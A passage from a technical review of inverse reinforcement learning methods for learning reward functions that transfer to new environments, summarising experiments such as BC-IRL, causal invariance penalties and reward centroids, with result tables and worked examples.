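with visits discounted and averaged over trajectories. If λ is 0.1 and the demonstrations visit a cell 0.2 times more often than the model expects, its weight is 2 above the mean. If the two agree, as they do for a cell that neither visits, the weight equals the mean. The other tasks therefore fill the gaps. (This gradient averages over the demonstrations, while the printed objective sums over them. Under a true prior, the penalty would matter less as demonstrations accumulated.)

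Gleave and Habryka tested the method on a 9 × 9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One demonstrator liked silver, another liked gold, and a third liked both, but they agreed about everything else. The algorithm received 1,000 trajectories from two of the demonstrators and between 1 and 100 from the third, whose reward it had to infer. Its input did not specify which cells were of the same type.

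With two trajectories from the third demonstrator, all five runs found a near-optimal policy. IRL on that demonstrator alone needed at least 50 trajectories in its best run, and several runs still earned a negative total reward after 100. Pooling all the trajectories as if they came from one person worked for the demonstrator who liked both metals, but never earned a positive total reward for the other two.

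The method failed for those two demonstrators when it had none of their trajectories. This makes sense because the average of someone who likes gold and someone who likes both metals favours gold, which is no use to someone who wants silver. With few trajectories, results varied widely between runs when the penalty strength λ was 0.01 or 1, and were most reliable at 0.1. With 20 trajectories, every strength tested gave near-optimal results.

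Far fewer demonstrations were needed in these experiments, but the new policies acted in the same grid as the demonstrators, so the experiments did not directly test changed dynamics. The mean would also preserve any mistake that all three demonstrators shared, just as closeness to a reference reward does.

The penalty compares weights, which is a problem for neural networks. Gleave and Habryka point out that a small change in some of a network's parameters can alter the reward greatly, while a large change in others barely affects it. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced two years later, avoids this problem by comparing the rewards themselves.

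For networks, they instead looked for a good starting point for AIRL. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a task, runs several steps of AIRL from the current starting point, and moves the starting point part of the way towards the result. They tested it on a car in a valley with a flag on each side, where one flag gave a reward of 100 and the other a penalty of 100. When the correct flag was always on the same side, both this method and ordinary AIRL found near-optimal policies. When the side changed randomly between episodes, ordinary AIRL was unreliable even with 100 trajectories, and the new method failed too, because it depends on AIRL making progress on each task.

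### One reward component shared by every task

The strongest possible pull towards the mean would make the tasks' rewards identical. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, do this for one part of the reward and leave the rest free to vary. They assume that

reward for task t = known reward for task t + shared common-sense reward

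For a household robot, the known part might reward mopping the floor, and the shared part might reward handling fragile objects gently. Each task has its own policy and discriminator. The discriminators have AIRL's usual form, except that they all share the learned function f, and each adds its task's known reward to it. A pattern that helps identify the expert in only one task is therefore less likely to end up in f.

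Glazer and colleagues used simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They invented two common-sense rewards, one for moving the arm at a target speed and one for keeping the total size of its actions near a target value. Neither depends on the task, so both should be easy to transfer.

They first learned the shared part from 60,000 trajectories of a single task. The policy that AIRL trained alongside the reward function behaved as intended. A new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward function did not behave as intended, even with the same task and target position. The learned speed reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one, a Pearson distance of 0.64.

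The table shows the results with more varied demonstrations. For comparison, the last row shows how agents trained on the task reward alone behaved.

| Source of the common-sense reward | Where the new policies trained | Speed, as a share of the target | Action size, as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, five target positions | Same task, new positions | 82–93% | 90–92% |
| One task, five target positions | Other tasks | 20–50% | 43–63% |
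| Six tasks, five positions each | An unseen task | 86% | 92% |
| None | The same unseen task | 40% | 52% |

Varying the target position was enough for transfer to new positions but not to new tasks. On new tasks, the agents behaved about as they might have with no common-sense reward. Varying the task solved this problem, and the learned speed reward then had a correlation of 0.88 with the true one on the unseen task (a Pearson distance of 0.24). More data does not explain the improvement from varying the position, because the five positions together supplied 50,000 trajectories, fewer than the single position had.

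The known task rewards were essential. When Glazer and colleagues ran a version of AIRL that had to infer the whole reward for each task, its agents completed the unseen task in only about two-thirds of attempts, even though this version had received demonstrations of it. Agents trained with the shared component succeeded at least 98.9% of the time.

This method adds evidence from situations where the experts have to do different things, whereas ParIRL's experts act in the same environment. That evidence can separate what the experts value from what one task required, but only if somebody can write down each task reward correctly. If every task reward contained the same error, the shared part of the reward would probably contain it too, with the opposite sign.

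### Penalising features that vary between groups

Demonstrators often reach the same goal in different ways. If most of them happen to take the left-hand road, IRL may infer that the left-hand road is valuable in itself. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, try to prevent this by keeping the groups of demonstrations separate and adding a penalty for each:

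λ × (rate at which the group's loss changes with w, at w = 1)²

The number w multiplies the learned reward. If moving w away from 1 would lower a group's loss, the reward function could suit that group better. The penalty is zero only when the same reward function is at its best scale for every group. In maximum entropy IRL, they show that the loss's rate of change is the difference between the group's average feature counts and the model's expected counts.

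Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of one group's trips use the left-hand road, compared with 20% of the other's. A model fitted to the pooled trips predicts 50%. The ordinary gradient is zero, because the differences of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel. The penalty squares the differences before adding them, which gives 0.18. The algorithm uses the penalty to adjust the network that computes the features. If the network stops distinguishing between the roads and represents only arrival at the destination, which every trip includes, the penalty falls to zero.

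This approach removes differences between experts as accidental, whereas ParIRL preserves them as preferences. If one group takes the left-hand road because it is safer, removing the feature would discard important information. If both groups share an outdated map, they agree, so the penalty does not correct the error.

Ovinnikov and colleagues illustrated the method on a grid where three groups took different routes, with far more trajectories for one route than for the others. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL gave high rewards along the demonstrated paths, while the penalised version produced a reward that accounted for the different routes. They judged this by looking at maps of the rewards.

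A more demanding test used five simulated robots. For each robot, a reward function was inferred from ten trajectories, the robot's physical properties were changed, and new policies were trained from scratch. The table gives the true return after a change in body mass, averaged over five seeds. The smoothness penalty, a standard alternative, limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change when its input changes slightly.

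| Robot | AIRL, no penalty | AIRL, smoothness penalty | AIRL, causal invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2D | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

They made three other changes, to the joints, the actuators and the friction of the ground. The causal invariance penalty gave a higher average return than no penalty in all 20 combinations of robot and change, and a higher average return than the smoothness penalty in 18. Many of the differences between the two penalties are small compared with the spread between seeds. For Walker2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty also gave most of the improvement over plain AIRL, so the improvement may come more from a smoother reward function than from causal invariance.

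Three features of the experiment weaken the result further:

- Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty strength that performed best for each robot. They tried four strengths of their own penalty and two of the smoothness penalty. Someone without the true reward could not choose this way.
- The demonstrations varied because the researchers added random noise to the actions of a trained policy. This is unlike groups of people with different habits.
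- The tables cover only the changed robots. Plain AIRL's rewards might have failed to train a new policy for the original Walker2D or Hopper as well, as they did in PointMaze.

In the original environments, the penalty made no significant difference to the policies trained alongside the reward functions. Its effect appeared only when new policies were trained.

### Holding rewards near moving targets

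RIZE, Karimi and Ebadzadeh's method, uses a penalty to keep the rewards for expert steps near one adjustable number and the rewards for the policy's steps near another. Each number moves towards the average reward in its group. When both reach those averages, the penalty equals the variance of the reward across the expert's steps plus the variance across the policy's steps. Reducing this penalty flattens the reward within each group, which may steady training but gives a new policy little indication of which states are closer to the goal.

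Karimi and Ebadzadeh tested RIZE on four simulated robots with three or ten demonstrations. They report that RIZE was the only one of four methods to match the expert on Humanoid, and that three demonstrations were enough. Their main graphs show the best quarter of episodes, which favours methods with occasional successes. Fixing either target at zero worsened performance on Ant, as did raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.6.

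All these scores come from policies trained alongside the reward function in the original environment. They show that RIZE can imitate an expert from little data, but not whether the reward function transfers to other environments.

### Training the reward through the policy

AIRL trains a reward function to separate the expert's behaviour from the policy's. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, argue that this encourages high rewards close to the demonstrated states and low rewards everywhere else, leaving a new policy lost when it starts somewhere unfamiliar. Their method instead judges a reward function by the policy that it produces. Each round has four steps:

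1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the current reward function scores the states it reaches.
2. An ordinary reinforcement-learning update changes the policy to earn more of that reward.
3. The algorithm measures the average squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's, in the states from the demonstrations.
4. It adjusts the reward function to reduce this difference, using the chain rule to trace the effect of each reward through the policy update.

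For example, suppose the policy's average action in some state is 0 and the expert's is 1, so the squared difference is 1. While exploring, the policy tries both 0.5 and −0.5. A higher reward for the state that follows 0.5 would move the policy's average up, say to 0.1, and reduce the squared difference to 0.81. The algorithm therefore raises the reward for that state. The expert may never have visited it, so exploration provides training data outside the demonstrations.

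In the first test, an agent had to reach the centre of a square in five steps. The four demonstrations started near the corners, and new policies started in areas that did not overlap with the demonstrations' starting points. After five million training steps, the squared distance between the policies' final position and the goal averaged 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's. It averaged 0.36 with an exact version of maximum entropy IRL, so approximations in AIRL do not explain the whole gap. The test used only three seeds, and the standard errors for AIRL and exact maximum entropy IRL were larger than their averages.

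With longer training, policies trained on AIRL's reward almost closed the gap, reaching 0.08 after 15 million steps. So the reward function peaked near the right place but did little to guide policies there. An EPIC penalty does not address this problem directly, because shaping, which can guide a policy towards a goal, does not affect EPIC distance. Two reward functions at a distance of 0 can therefore differ greatly in how easily a policy learns from them.

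In a harder version with an obstacle, BC-IRL's advantage over exact maximum entropy IRL almost disappeared. BC-IRL averaged 0.79, exact maximum entropy IRL 0.83 and AIRL 1.42. The policy trained alongside BC-IRL's reward reached 0.08, but new policies trained from similar starting points did worse, at 0.62. BC-IRL can therefore fail in the same way as AIRL. A simple hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal also worked better than the learned one.

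The second task used a simulated arm with seven joints, which had 20 time steps to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. In the 100 demonstrations, the targets lay inside a cube with sides of 20 cm. Szot and colleagues then drew targets from larger cubes, the largest with about 21 times the volume of the original, and trained new policies there. The table gives success rates over three seeds, and its last column shows the rates for AIRL's own policy, reused without further training.

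| Side of the test cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | AIRL's policy reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 40 cm | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 55 cm | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

In the original cube, AIRL's reward trained new policies that succeeded 96% of the time. Its poor result in the largest cube is therefore a failure to generalise to new targets. The failure in Meta-World was different, because there AIRL's reward could not train a new policy even on the original task. In the largest cube, inferring a reward function had no advantage over copying the policy. Removing the original region from the test, so that every target was unfamiliar, hardly changed the results.

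More demonstrations from the same small cube did not help AIRL. In one comparison, its success rate in the largest cube was 0.42 with five demonstrations and 0.38 with 100. BC-IRL's was 0.69 with five and 0.76 with 100, a small difference given the spread between seeds. This fits the earlier point that more demonstrations of the same kind leave the same ambiguities about the reward function.

BC-IRL also did better with a three-fingered robot hand. With a single demonstration and varied starting positions, its error was about half of AIRL's. But it needs a differentiable policy update, which rules out some efficient algorithms. It can also be sensitive to settings. On the original arm task, raising the policy's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the success rate from 1.00 to 0.28.

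The environment's dynamics stayed the same in all these tests. BC-IRL also cannot determine preferences that the demonstrations don't reveal, such as whether the expert prefers B or C when it always goes to A.

### Averaging the rewards that fit

When the demonstrations cannot decide between several reward functions, an algorithm can take all of them into account. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways to choose a policy for a new environment:

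- **Best case.** Choose any reward function that fits and optimise it. This works if the choice happens to be right.
- **Worst case.** Choose the policy whose largest possible regret, across all the reward functions that fit, is as small as possible.
- **Average case.** Choose the policy with the lowest average regret across those functions.

Lazzati and Metelli favour the average because the first approach is too optimistic and the second can be too cautious and hard to compute. Regret is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. The average best achievable return is the same whatever policy the agent chooses. The policy's own return is linear in the reward, so its average across many reward functions equals its return under the average function. An agent can therefore minimise its average regret by optimising a single reward function, the average of those that fit. They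 call this average the centroid.

In the A, B, C example, suppose each value could be anything from −1 to 1, and the expert always goes to A. The reward functions that fit this behaviour are those that give A the highest value. Their average is (0.5, −0.25, −0.25), so B and C tie. An arbitrary choice from the same set could rank C far above B without any evidence that C is better.

If A becomes unreachable, the average still doesn't show whether B or C is the better destination. The worst-case approach would choose between them at random, which reduces the largest possible expected regret from 20 to 10 when γ is 0.9.

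The average depends on how much weight each reward function gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving every function in this range equal weight favours some policies over others. Suppose one door leads to a room and another to a hall with three exits, and the agent receives a reward only on entering the room or leaving by an exit. If all four rewards have the same range, equal weighting makes each equally likely to be the largest, so it implies a 75% chance, before any demonstrations, that the expert prefers the hall. Lazzati and Metelli propose weightings that remove this kind of bias for three common behavioural models, give formulas for the resulting averages, and provide an algorithm that estimates them from existing demonstrations.

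Averaging reward functions has a practical advantage over choosing one arbitrarily, because false bonuses that differ between them tend to cancel out. McKinney and colleagues saw a similar effect when they averaged five networks. A distance penalty lacks this advantage because it keeps the new reward function close to a particular reference, including any false bonus in that reference.

But the average adds no information about what the expert wants, and it relies on the assumed behavioural model. Lazzati and Metelli's theory also covers environments with finitely many states and actions. Their numerical simulations illustrate how the resulting behaviour relates to the expert's, but do not include robot tasks like those in the other studies.

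### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If the demonstrator is still available, blocking the road to A can show directly whether they prefer B or C. Under maximum causal entropy, with returns of 10, 8 and 0 for A, B and C, about 12% of ordinary trips go to B, so it takes about eight trips on average to see one that favours B over C. With the road to A blocked, the next trip goes to B with a probability of 99.97%. That trip is about 3,000 times as likely under the correct ranking as under one that swaps the values of B and C. Blocking the road saves more trips when the demonstrator is more skilful, because a more skilful demonstrator goes to B less often while A is open.

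A good environment is one where the reward functions that still fit predict different behaviour. Blocking the road to C would help no more than an ordinary trip, because the demonstrator would still go to A about 88% of the time.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach and chooses the environments in which to ask for demonstrations. It builds on repeated IRL, which Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh introduced in 2017. In repeated IRL, as Gleave and Habryka describe it, the demonstrator performs a series of tasks whose rewards share an unknown component, and the algorithm is given the part specific to each task. Glazer and colleagues make the same assumption. Repeated IRL can resolve ambiguity that would remain after any amount of data from one task.

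New environments can also expose a wrong behavioural model. If the demonstrators in the earlier example have an outdated map that swaps the roads to B and C, blocking the road to A would not reveal the mistake, because they would still take the wrong road. Placing them in B or C, with the option to leave, might reveal it. A penalty on the distance between rewards inferred from the old trips could not provide this evidence.

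### When no new demonstrations are available

Sometimes the demonstrator has retired, or the only data are old records. The remedies then differ in what else they require.

| Remedy | What it needs besides demonstrations of the task |
|---|---|
| Distance penalty | A reference reward |
| Pull towards the mean (Gleave and Habryka) | Demonstrations of related tasks |
| Shared component (Glazer and colleagues) | Demonstrations of several tasks, and a known reward for each |
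| Causal invariance (Ovinnikov and colleagues) | Demonstrations divided into suitable groups |
| BC-IRL (Szot and colleagues) | An environment or simulator for practice, and a differentiable policy update |
| Centroid (Lazzati and Metelli) | A weighting of the possible reward functions |
| Active IRL | A demonstrator who can act in new environments |

BC-IRL and the centroid are still possible with only one old set of demonstrations from a single task. They can make better use of the data, but neither can recover a preference that the data do not contain.

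One possible source is an earlier reward function that has worked well in practice, even if its demonstrations no longer exist or are too private to share. Of the remedies in the table, only the distance penalty can use such a function directly. Suppose the old trips all go to A, and the trusted function is (2, 1, 0). A squared penalty with a target distance of 0 and ParIRL's weight of 9 adds nothing to the loss for (2, 1, 0). It adds 2.25 for (2, 0, 1), which is 0.5 away when the three states count equally. The penalty therefore settles the order of B and C, which the demonstrations leave open. If the trusted function ranked B and C wrongly, the penalty would add the same 2.25 to the loss for the function that ranked them correctly.
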